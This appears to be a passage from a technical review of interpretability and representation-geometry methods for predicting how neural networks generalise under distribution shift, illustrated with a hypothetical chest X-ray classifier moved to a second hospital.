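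*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random-label control may be unnaturally easy and suit a probe that only memorises, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in the control, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so a difference in selectivity between two networks doesn't have a single cause.

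Researchers now design random-label controls to test for specific shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to distinguish language models' internal states associated with success on a task from those associated with failure. If success is more common at some positions in the text, such a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.263 AUROC on the Qwen model and 0.284 on the Llama model.

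### The best layer to probe depends on the shift

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found that a network's last layer, which evaluators often probe, is a poor choice when the data have shifted. They took a vision transformer (an image network built from a stack of similar blocks) with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet, and trained linear probes on its layers to name the objects in 11 other image collections. The last layers were the best to probe when the network had first been fine-tuned on the collection. Without fine-tuning, the last layers got worse as the shift grew, and the middle layers were less affected.

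Accuracy also depended on where within a block the representation was read. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers for three places: the block's output (the standard choice), the input to its feedforward part (which processes each position separately), and the activations inside that part.

| Images | Block output | Feedforward input | Feedforward activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
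| Pets | 89.2% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.8% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.8% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% |

The feedforward activations were the best place to read from on seven of the 11 collections, mostly the strongly shifted ones, but scored five to seven points lower where the shift was mild. Odonnat and colleagues recommend the feedforward input to anyone who doesn't know how strong the shift is. They had no direct measure of the shift either, so they inferred it from how much fine-tuning helped. They studied a single network and picked the best layer for each collection using labelled images from that collection.

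These probes were also trained on the new images, so the experiment shows where the information survives but doesn't test whether a probe trained only on the original data can still find it. Such probes often fail. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a language model's answer is right. Right and wrong answers were partly separable in the hidden states on familiar data, but the separation largely disappeared for probes trained on a different task. New probes trained on each dataset still did well, so the information was present but had a different relation to correctness. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes that grade the language level of essays. In Qwen3-4B, linear probes on layers after about layer 25 captured nothing that carried over to other essay collections.

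If the scanner probe's accuracy falls from 94% to 60% at the second hospital, the evaluator should train a new probe there before concluding that the network no longer encodes the scanner. The scanner labels can be taken from the image files, even though the hospital has no diagnoses.

### Removing what the probe found

A layer can contain information that the rest of the network ignores. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on the scanner type, the evaluator has to change the information and let the network finish its computation. The simplest way is to delete the direction the probe found. With w scaled to length 1,

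$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

sets the probe's reading to the same value for every image. If accuracy then drops, researchers often conclude that the network needed the information, and if it doesn't, that the network ignored it.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a layer records a fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. If the later layers use the first copy, the network fails even though the layer still contains the fact. If they use the second copy, the network's behaviour does not change even though it depends on the fact.

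The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang used small networks of five designs on tasks such as parity, where the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly fitted probe was within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. The remedy is to keep fitting new probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats guessing. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

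Repeated deletion reversed the earlier conclusion. On parity and a similar task, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting directions repeatedly removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above guessing in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. The process usually reached its limit of 100 of the layer's 128 directions with some information remaining. In one training run, though, it removed everything a linear probe could read about parity and the network still solved the task, as would be expected if the network did not use that information. A nonlinear copy of the information could also have survived, since the method removes only what linear probes can find.

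Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can miss the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most harm. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a language model, to track nested brackets. The probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8%, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points.

For the X-ray network, deleting the probe's direction changes only four of 1,000 diagnoses, but a new probe can still predict the scanner type with 93% accuracy. The small number of changes is therefore weak evidence about whether the network uses the scanner type. Deleting 20 directions, out of 1,024 dimensions, lowers a new probe's accuracy to 51%, so those 20 directions hold nearly all the scanner information a linear probe can read.

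### Swapping information between two inputs

Deletion can put a layer into a state that no real image would produce. An interchange intervention avoids some of this problem by replacing the information with the value it has for another real input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using the term interchangeably with "activation patching". The steps are:

1. Choose a base input, whose answer is under study, and a source input that differs from it in the property.
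2. Run the source through the network and save the activations at the chosen place.
3. Run the base up to the same place and replace its activations there with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish, and compare the new answer with the base's original answer.

If $f_{>l}$ stands for everything the network does after layer l, the new answer is $f_{>l}(h_{\text{source}})$, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes it. In an ordinary image classifier, swapping the whole layer is pointless, because the later layers then receive exactly what the source would have given them and return the source's answer. The evaluator should swap only the part that holds the property. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this part, the mixed representation is

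$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,h_{\text{source}}$$

With a base of (3, 1), a source of (−2, 5) and the property in the first coordinate, the result is (−2, 1).

The software library *pyvene* (2024) uses the prompts "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is" to illustrate how to test whether a model uses encoded information. It replaces three numbers in the model's representation of one token in the first prompt with their values from the second. If those numbers encode the country, the model should now answer Rome. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) reports a similar swap in a small network that fills in hidden parts of a board. Replacing the code for one object with the code for another made the network complete the board as if it had seen the second object.

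Researchers score a hypothesis about how a network works by writing it as a simple program and running both the network and the program on the same input. In each, they replace an internal value with the corresponding value from a second input. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of input pairs for which the network and the program then give the same answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats the match as a matter of degree, since few networks match a simple program exactly.

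The evaluator hypothesises that the X-ray network ignores the scanner type. If so, swapping the 20 scanner directions should not change any diagnosis. The evaluator takes 500 base images from fixed scanners and pairs each with a portable-scanner image of a patient with the same true diagnosis. As a control, the evaluator also swaps the same 20 directions into each base image from another fixed-scanner image with the same diagnosis.

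| Source of the swapped part | Unchanged | Changed to pneumonia | Changed to no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another fixed scanner | 490 | 5 | 5 |
| Portable scanner | 430 | 62 | 8 |

The hypothesis scores 98% with the control sources and 86% with the portable ones. The diagnosis therefore depends partly on the scanner, and portable images make a diagnosis of pneumonia more likely. If the second hospital also uses portable scanners for healthier patients, it should expect more false alarms. If the portable sources had changed only 11 or 12 diagnoses, the evaluator would have concluded that the network encodes the scanner type but makes little use of it on these images.

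The 20 directions may still encode more than the scanner type. Portable patients tend to be sicker, even among those with the same diagnosis, so the swap may also transfer signs of severe illness. Lee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. A neuron that responds to doctors could represent the profession or the gender, and only different data can show which. To separate scanner type from severity, the evaluator could use portable images of patients who were not seriously ill. A swap can also mislead by changing the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use, as in a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues that Jiang cites.

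### Predicting which answers are right after a shift

Interventions may also help to predict errors on new data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this on five tasks with the 2024 language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the name task, the model reads that Anna and Ben were at school and that Ben decided to give someone a book, and it must give the name that occurs only once, Anna. In the price task, it decides whether a price lies between two bounds. The other tasks are naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from.

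The team's main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate result that a correct solution needs. In the name task, this is the position of the unrepeated name. Anna comes first, so the value is "first". To test the sentence about Anna and Ben, the method uses it as the source and takes as bases other sentences that the model has answered correctly. Suppose a base mentions Carl and Dora and then repeats Carl, so its own answer is Dora. With the position swapped in from the test sentence, the model should answer Carl, the first name. The score is the share of bases that give the predicted answer:

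$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer to base } i \text{ after the swap} = \text{predicted answer}\right]$$

A high score means the test sentence produced a clear value that works in many contexts. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way and that the answer is less likely to be right.

The evaluator must first find where the model stores this value. Huang and colleagues trained the directions in Q on 10,000 pairs of correctly answered home examples, to make swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, the method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it does need a known account of how the model solves the task, and k extra runs for every answer it checks.

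The team made two changes to each task that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the correct solution. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On home data, simpler methods often did as well as simulation. An ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on prices and 0.940 on Harry Potter, against 0.907 and 0.919 for simulation. Confidence scored 0.810 on the exam questions, slightly ahead of simulation at 0.785. Simulation led on names (0.999) and cities (0.924).

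After the shifts, simulation did best on eight of the ten tests and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows seven of the ten. The confidence column gives the best result from four ways to compute confidence, so it overstates how well confidence would do in practice, where nobody would know beforehand which one to use.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Simulation |
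|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam, distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
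| Harry Potter, rephrased question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The ordinary probe failed worst on the name task. Its AUROC was 0.822 on the original question but 0.444 on the rephrased one, which is no better than guessing. Confidence also fell, from 0.935 to 0.650. Part of the probe's problem was its location in the model. A probe trained where the model stores the position reached 0.665 on the rephrased question and 0.806 on Chinese names, compared with 0.607 for the ordinary probe on Chinese names. Simulation reached 0.997 on Chinese names, which shows that how the information is used also matters.

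Confidence did better than simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, and about as well on the cities in a new language and the rephrased Harry Potter question. It also did well when the shift was mild. In a further test, the prompt for the city task contained examples from a single country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and simulation scored 0.933 and 0.932. With cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence's score fell to 0.739, but simulation still scored 0.931.

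These tasks suit the method because researchers already had at least a partial account of how the model solves each one. For the exam questions, that account covers only how the model picks an option, not the law or algebra behind it, which is probably why simulation gained little there. Nobody has a comparable account of how a network diagnoses pneumonia. Simulation may also miss errors that the model makes consistently. When nobody knows the right answer, the evaluator has to take the predicted value from the model's own answer, so a clear but wrong value would score well. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), which applies the method to models that judge computer code, also treats what controls a verdict and whether the verdict is right as separate questions.

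A circuit is a small subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained language models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. The resulting circuits predicted the original model's errors better than ordinary circuits of the same size in 10 of 11 settings.

### Predicting a network's rule from its attention patterns

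A pattern inside a network can also predict its behaviour without causing it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like "(())", and the rest had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of each bracket but were badly nested, so a network's answers showed which rule it had learned.

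Every network scored at least 99% on strings like those in its training data, but they behaved very differently on the new strings. Sixty-six accepted all of the new strings, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 judged a string by its first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that rule for the familiar strings, because it fails on half of the unbalanced ones. Li's team suspects that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

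To predict the rule from home data, the team looked at attention, the step that sets how much each position contributes to a transformer's next computation. Each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. In some networks, a head's attention at the end of the string separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all the others, which is the information needed to check nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

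On networks not used to fit the predictors, the presence of such a head predicted the nesting rule with an AUROC of 0.85. A predictor that used only the training settings, such as the number of layers, reached 0.95. But when the test networks had a combination of settings missing from the fitting data, that predictor fell to 0.54, while the attention head still gave 0.73. The patterns are therefore most useful for a network unlike those already studied. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, a similar head had an AUROC of 0.76.

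The team then removed the patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. If the patterns implemented the nesting rule, removing them should have made the networks follow it less often. Networks whose heads always attended more to the violations got worse on the new strings. But networks whose heads switched between violations and other positions depending on how the string ended got better, so that pattern had made them follow the rule less often, even though it predicted the rule. Removing the pattern had almost no effect on the question networks.

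The result for the switching heads appeared only when the team classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on home data, removing either kind tended to lower accuracy. A quarter of the switching heads identified on home data behaved like the other kind on the new strings, so an account of what a head does can fail under the same shift it is supposed to help with.

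Removal lowered home accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects at home were only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effects on the new strings. The X-ray evaluator should therefore repeat the scanner swap on images from the second hospital. This requires only the scanner types and the network's answers, but without diagnoses the evaluator can no longer match the pairs by illness.

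Li and colleagues conclude that a pattern can be worth measuring even if it has no causal role, while Huang and colleagues found that causal features were the most reliable. Huang's team predicted which of one model's answers were right, whereas Li's team predicted which of many networks had learned a given rule. Across many networks, a side effect of learning the rule can be a sign of having learned it, even if it plays no causal role. But finding that sign requires training those networks and testing them on shifted data, and the hospital has only one network.

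## Predicting generalisation from the geometry of representations

Some proposed signs of good generalisation are geometric. A layer maps the images of each class to a cloud of points, and these signs describe how spread out each cloud is, how many dimensions it fills and how far it lies from the others. An evaluator can measure these properties on labelled home images.

A measurement means little without something to compare it with. Suppose the developer of the X-ray network has a second version with the same design and almost the same accuracy at the first hospital. The geometry of the two versions' representations is useful if the developer can use it to predict which version will do better on new data.

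### The spread and dimension of a cloud

Late in training, the points of each class often draw together until the cloud is close to a single point. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 as neural collapse. Chou and colleagues measure it with

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here P is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how points vary around the centre of their own class, and $\Sigma_B$ describes how the centres vary. Multiplying by $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ works like dividing by $\Sigma_B$, and tr adds up the diagonal. With one activation per image, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them and by P. A smaller value means stronger collapse. If the pneumonia and healthy clouds have centres at 2 and −2 and a variance of 1 each, NC1 is 1/4 divided by 2, or 0.125.

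The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a cloud fills. The evaluator finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies independently and records the variance λ along each:

$$D_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

A cloud with variances of 4, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 6²/(16 + 1 + 1), or 2. A cloud with three equal variances has a ratio of 3. Doubling every variance leaves the ratio unchanged, so it describes a cloud's shape, not its size. A cruder measure, the numerical rank, counts every direction whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest, and it is 3 for both clouds.

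Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2.

### Margins and the 2020 competition

Early attempts to predict generalisation relied on margins. A point's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for a deep network, so Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, approximated it at layer l by

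$$d(x^l) = \frac{f_i(x^l)-f_j(x^l)}{\lVert\nabla f_i(x^l)-\nabla f_j(x^l)\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. The denominator is how fast this gap can close as the representation moves. If an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia scores 3 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy, and the gap can close at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, the margin is 2/4 = 0.5.

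Raw margins depend on scale. Doubling all the activations in a layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves every answer the same but doubles the margins. The team therefore divided each margin by the square root of the layer's total variance, which also doubles.

A linear model predicted each network's generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) from five summary statistics of its margins at each of four layers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predictions correlated strongly with the true gaps. In one comparison, three networks learned their training images almost perfectly but scored 55%, 71% and 85% on test images, and the networks with higher test accuracy had larger margins. However, the linear model had been fitted to other networks whose gaps were known.

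*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. These numbers had to rank networks by their generalisation gap. Almost all of the 550 networks, which were divided into eight sets, fitted their training data nearly perfectly, so training accuracy did not help to rank them. Entrants developed their programs on four sets, and the organisers used the other four to choose the winner.

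The scoring compared networks in pairs and measured how much information the order of the programs' numbers gave about the order of the generalisation gaps. It held settings such as depth fixed so that a program could not score well just by detecting how deep a network was. Within one group of networks, a program that ordered half of the pairs correctly would score 0, one that ordered 77% correctly would score about 23, and one that ordered them all correctly would score 100.

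Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplied two quantities. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares the scatter S of two class clouds with the distance M between their centres:

$$\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

and averages the result over classes. Clouds with scatters of 1 and 2 and centres 6 apart give 0.5, and lower values mean tighter, better separated clouds. For the second quantity, the program blended pairs of training images from the same class and counted how often the network misclassified the blend.

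The table compares this entry with two margin measures. Natekar and Sharma also submitted the first, which measures margins on blended images. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel developed the second, "constrained margins", after the competition (*Input margins can predict generalization too*, 2023).

| Training images | Stage | Winning entry | Margins on blends | Constrained margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
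| CIFAR-10 | Development | 0.0 | 1.1 | 39.4 |
| SVHN | Development | 32.1 | 47.3 | 51.1 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | Development | 31.8 | 43.2 | 21.5 |
| CINIC-10, without it | Development | 15.9 | 34.6 | 5.1 |
| Flowers | Final | 44.0 | 11.5 | 30.5 |
| Pets | Final | 12.6 | 22.0 | 12.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Final | 9.2 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with altered copies | Final | 25.9 | 20.8 | 51.5 |

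The measures carried over poorly from one set to another. Margins on blends averaged 31.6 in development, ahead of the winning entry's 19.9, but only 13.9 in the final, where the winner averaged 22.9. The winning entry scored zero on the first CIFAR-10 set and 25.9 on the second, whose networks had a different design. Scores also depended on the choice of layer. On the first CIFAR-10 set, the Davies–Bouldin index scored 1.8 computed on the first layer and 25.2 on a later layer that Natekar and Sharma picked to suit those networks.

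Mouton and colleagues argue that ordinary margins at the input predict generalisation poorly because the nearest boundary often lies in a meaningless direction. For example, the border pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are always black. Turning them grey may change a network's answer, but real images never have grey borders. Their constrained margins measure the distance to the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. This raised the average Kendall rank correlation with test accuracy from 0.24 to 0.66. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the share in the right order rose from 62% to 83%.

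Constrained margins are also sensitive to a network's design. In the first CIFAR-10 set, the relation between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six. The two CINIC-10 sets differ only in whether the networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the score falls from 21.5 with it to 5.1 without it.

The competition also tested predictions of performance on new images from the training source. These predictions matter little to the hospitals, because that performance can already be measured directly on the first hospital's 1,000 labelled images.

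### Effective dimension and utility

Chou and colleagues wanted to predict a network's performance on new classes from measurements on the classes it was trained on. The participation ratio gives equal weight to every point in a class's cloud, although points near another class matter more for telling the two classes apart. Their main measures therefore give more weight to the points that determine whether a flat boundary can separate the clouds.

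They start from a test of separability. Project the clouds onto a few random directions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical number $N_{crit}$ is the smallest number of directions for which this succeeds at least half the time, so a low value means that the classes are easy to separate. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

$$N_{crit} = \frac{P\,D_{\mathrm{eff}}}{\Psi_{\mathrm{eff}}\left(1+R_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-2}\right)}$$

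The effective dimension $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of dimensions that the clouds fill, weighted as described above. The effective radius $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is their spread relative to their centres. The utility $\Psi_{\mathrm{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds without making them correspondingly easier to separate. It approaches 0 as the clouds shrink to single points.

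With two classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, $N_{crit}$ is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the dimension halves $N_{crit}$ to between 5 and 6. A lower dimension therefore makes the home classes easier to separate, but in the experiments it was a bad sign for generalisation to new classes.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

The team trained networks from five design families on CIFAR-10. For each design they trained 96 networks, one for every combination of two training algorithms, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test images. The team then trained a linear probe on each network's second-to-last layer to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which are in CIFAR-10, and recorded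 the probe's accuracy.

Networks with a higher participation ratio, effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did better on the new classes. This held for every architecture, both training algorithms, and deeper and shallower networks, and when downsized ImageNet images replaced CIFAR-100. The measures worked about as well on training images as on test images. Test accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of active neurons, correlated weakly and inconsistently with performance on the new classes. NC1 was also less consistent. Numerical rank worked in most settings but failed in a few, including when VGG-19, one of the deeper architectures, was trained with one of the two algorithms.

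### Choosing between published ImageNet networks

Chou and colleagues then tested the measures on networks that other people had trained. The software library PyTorch offers 20 designs with two sets of weights each. The newer set, v2, always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers picked the set with both the higher effective dimension and the higher utility, but made no choice unless both differences exceeded the measurement error. They again used linear probes to compare the two sets on nine other image datasets. The table shows eight of the designs, with v1 before v2 in each cell.

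| Design | Effective dimension | Utility | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on cars | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V3 | 13.1, 10.1 | 0.956, 0.924 | 74.0%, 75.3% | 53.3%, 50.0% | 7 of 9 |
| RegNet X (1.6GF) | 11.4, 9.2 | 0.935, 0.908 | 77.0%, 79.7% | 54.0%, 40.5% | 8 of 9 |
| RegNet X (32GF) | 10.2, 8.8 | 0.930, 0.905 | 80.6%, 83.0% | 54.9%, 47.2% | 7 of 9 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.5, 9.1 | 0.920, 0.910 | 78.3%, 82.3% | 48.0%, 40.6% | 7 of 9 |
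| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.2, 10.6 | 0.914, 0.925 | 78.5%, 81.6% | 42.3%, 47.5% | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.6, 8.9 | 0.956, 0.928 | 81.9%, 85.3% | 80.0%, 77.9% | 7 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.6, 6.5 | 0.947, 0.888 | 85.2%, 88.1% | 84.2%, 87.2% | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.9, 8.3 | 0.946, 0.907 | 85.7%, 88.6% | 85.5%, 88.9% | 1 of 9 |

The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. These comparisons cover the 14 pairs with a verdict in the paper's table, each tested on nine collections, although the number of such pairs is given as 15 in the text. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time, but that figure equals 67 out of 180, so it apparently covers all 20 pairs, including those without a verdict. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 40 times, or 32%.

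The two totals together show how well v2 did under each verdict:

| Verdict of the rule | Pairs | Comparisons | Won by v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose v1 | 13 | 117 | 32 (27%) |
| No verdict | 6 | 54 | 27 (50%) |
| Choose v2 | 1 | 9 | 8 (89%) |

This is the hoped-for pattern, but the last row covers only one design, Wide ResNet. Always choosing the older weights, regardless of geometry, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The rule was right in seven more, a lead that comes entirely from Wide ResNet. The comparisons also aren't independent, because eight of the 14 pairs belong to the RegNet family. The experiment is strong evidence against choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but much weaker evidence that these two measures can be used to identify the better weights. Other geometric measures, including NC1 and the participation ratio, were right in 62% to 76% of their comparisons,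 alone or in pairs.

The rule did badly on the two largest vision transformers, ViT-L and ViT-H, where it was right in five of 18 comparisons. ViT-L has the largest fall in effective dimension of any pair, yet its v2 weights did better on five of the nine collections. In the transformer pairs, unlike the others, ImageNet training changed only the final classifier in v1 but the whole network in v2. This difference cannot fully explain the failures, because the smaller ViT-B has the same kind of pair and the rule was right for it on seven of the nine collections.

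The advantage also depends on keeping the network frozen. When the team let all the weights adapt to pictures of flowers or cars, both versions reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster.

On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, where the classes stay the same and the original classifier still applies, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not in every case. The second hospital's problem is closer to this than to transfer to new classes, because the hospital wants the same two diagnoses on images from other machines. It therefore should not reject the more accurate version of the X-ray network just because its clouds have fewer dimensions. The geometric evidence would be more relevant if the hospital froze the network and trained a new final classifier for another disease.

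### When compact representations help and when they hurt

Other researchers had linked compact representations to good generalisation. Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that image networks with a low intrinsic dimension in their final layers tended to be more accurate on test images. Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that neural collapse can extend to new classes if a network trains on enough classes with many examples of each. But Zhu and colleagues improved performance on shifted data in 2023 by encouraging varied, uncorrelated features. Studies of the "tunnel effect" found that probes become less accurate on out-of-distribution data where numerical rank drops from one layer to the next.

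The classes a network has to recognise explain much of the conflict. To separate pneumonia from healthy lungs, the X-ray network needs only the features that distinguish the two. It can discard the size of the heart, which makes its clouds more compact with little or no loss of accuracy on the original task. A new classifier for heart failure trained on these representations would then lack the feature it needs most. Galanti's condition fits this account, because a network that has to distinguish many classes can discard less.

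The networks' stage of training also matters. Chou and colleagues point out that untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds and generalise badly, because most of the variation in those clouds is irrelevant to any task. Training has to remove much of this variation. They compared only networks that had already reached similar home accuracy, and among those a higher dimension was better. So the best dimension probably lies between that of an untrained network and that of a fully collapsed one. A network with an unusually high effective dimension and poor home accuracy may have learned too little.

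An experiment outside image classification also suggests an intermediate optimum. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, generated data from systems fully described by three variables, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. They randomly rotated each system into ten dimensions, added noise and trained a network to predict the system's next state. A network with a bottleneck, a narrow layer through which all information must pass, could predict both new rotations and systems missing from its training data. A network without the bottleneck fitted the training data but failed on both.

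However, errors fell as the bottleneck widened, until it had ten units, the same as the input. Even then, its activity filled only about three dimensions, the true dimensionality of the system. The successful network had therefore removed the noise and kept everything that described the system. It is less clear whether compression itself was necessary, because the bottleneck was also the only layer that learned features. The layers before it were fixed and the one after it was a linear readout, so removing the bottleneck may also have removed the feature learning.

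### Telling memorising networks apart

A network can fit its training data without learning anything that generalises. Zhang and colleagues shuffled ImageNet's labels at random and found that the image network InceptionV3 could still fit them. The labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures, so the network could only memorise them.

Khaitan and Banerjee looked for a measure that separates such networks from normally trained ones. They studied connections instead of activations. The contribution of neuron j to neuron i in the next layer is $w_{ij}a_j$, the weight times the activation. They call a connection significant for an image if this contribution is large compared with the others, and record the share of each class's images for which it is significant. If the share is p for one class and q for another, the connection separates the two classes by

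$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A connection that is significant for 80% of pneumonia images and 20% of healthy ones contributes 0.83 (with natural logarithms), and one that is significant equally often for both contributes nothing. The table gives the average separation between classes for InceptionV3. ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other renditions of objects from ImageNet's classes. The last column uses a distance measure based only on activations.

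| InceptionV3 | Connections, ImageNet | Connections, ImageNet-R | Activations, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.008 | 0.026 | 13.6 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.012 | 0.006 | 29.6 |
| Trained on correct labels | 0.365 | 0.064 | 15.7 |

The connection measure gives the network trained on shuffled labels almost the same separation as an untrained one, while normal training increases the separation about 45-fold. The memorising network seems to separate the classes best when the activation measure is used instead. The connection measure gave a similar result for a small network on CIFAR-10, with a separation of 0.012 both untrained and after training on shuffled labels, and 0.282 after training on correct labels. The correctly trained network's separation fell to 0.193 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.116 on matching classes from TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, so the measure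 tracks the severity of the shift.

Khaitan and Banerjee had also expected each class to use its connections more consistently after training, but in their figures for InceptionV3, the entropy that measures inconsistency rose from 0.04 to 0.30.

The comparison with memorising networks rests on only two networks, and the way the team selected them may have affected the result. The team analysed the copy of each network that scored highest on validation images. A network trained on shuffled labels performs at chance on such images, so its best copy could come from any point in training, perhaps before it had memorised much. That would also make it look untrained. An ordinary test set is enough to identify a network that has memorised everything. The measure would be more valuable if it detected networks that had memorised only part of their data, such as a few hundred wrongly labelled X-rays,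 but the team did not test this.

### Adding a few images from the new source

Measurements made only on home data rank networks the same way whatever the next hospital is like. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) also uses a small number of unlabelled images from the new source, as few as five, to choose among copies of a network saved during training. It summarises the activations in every layer separately for home and new images, and tracks how both summaries change from copy to copy. While they move in the same direction, further training probably helps on both sources. The method picks the copy at which they start to move in opposite directions.

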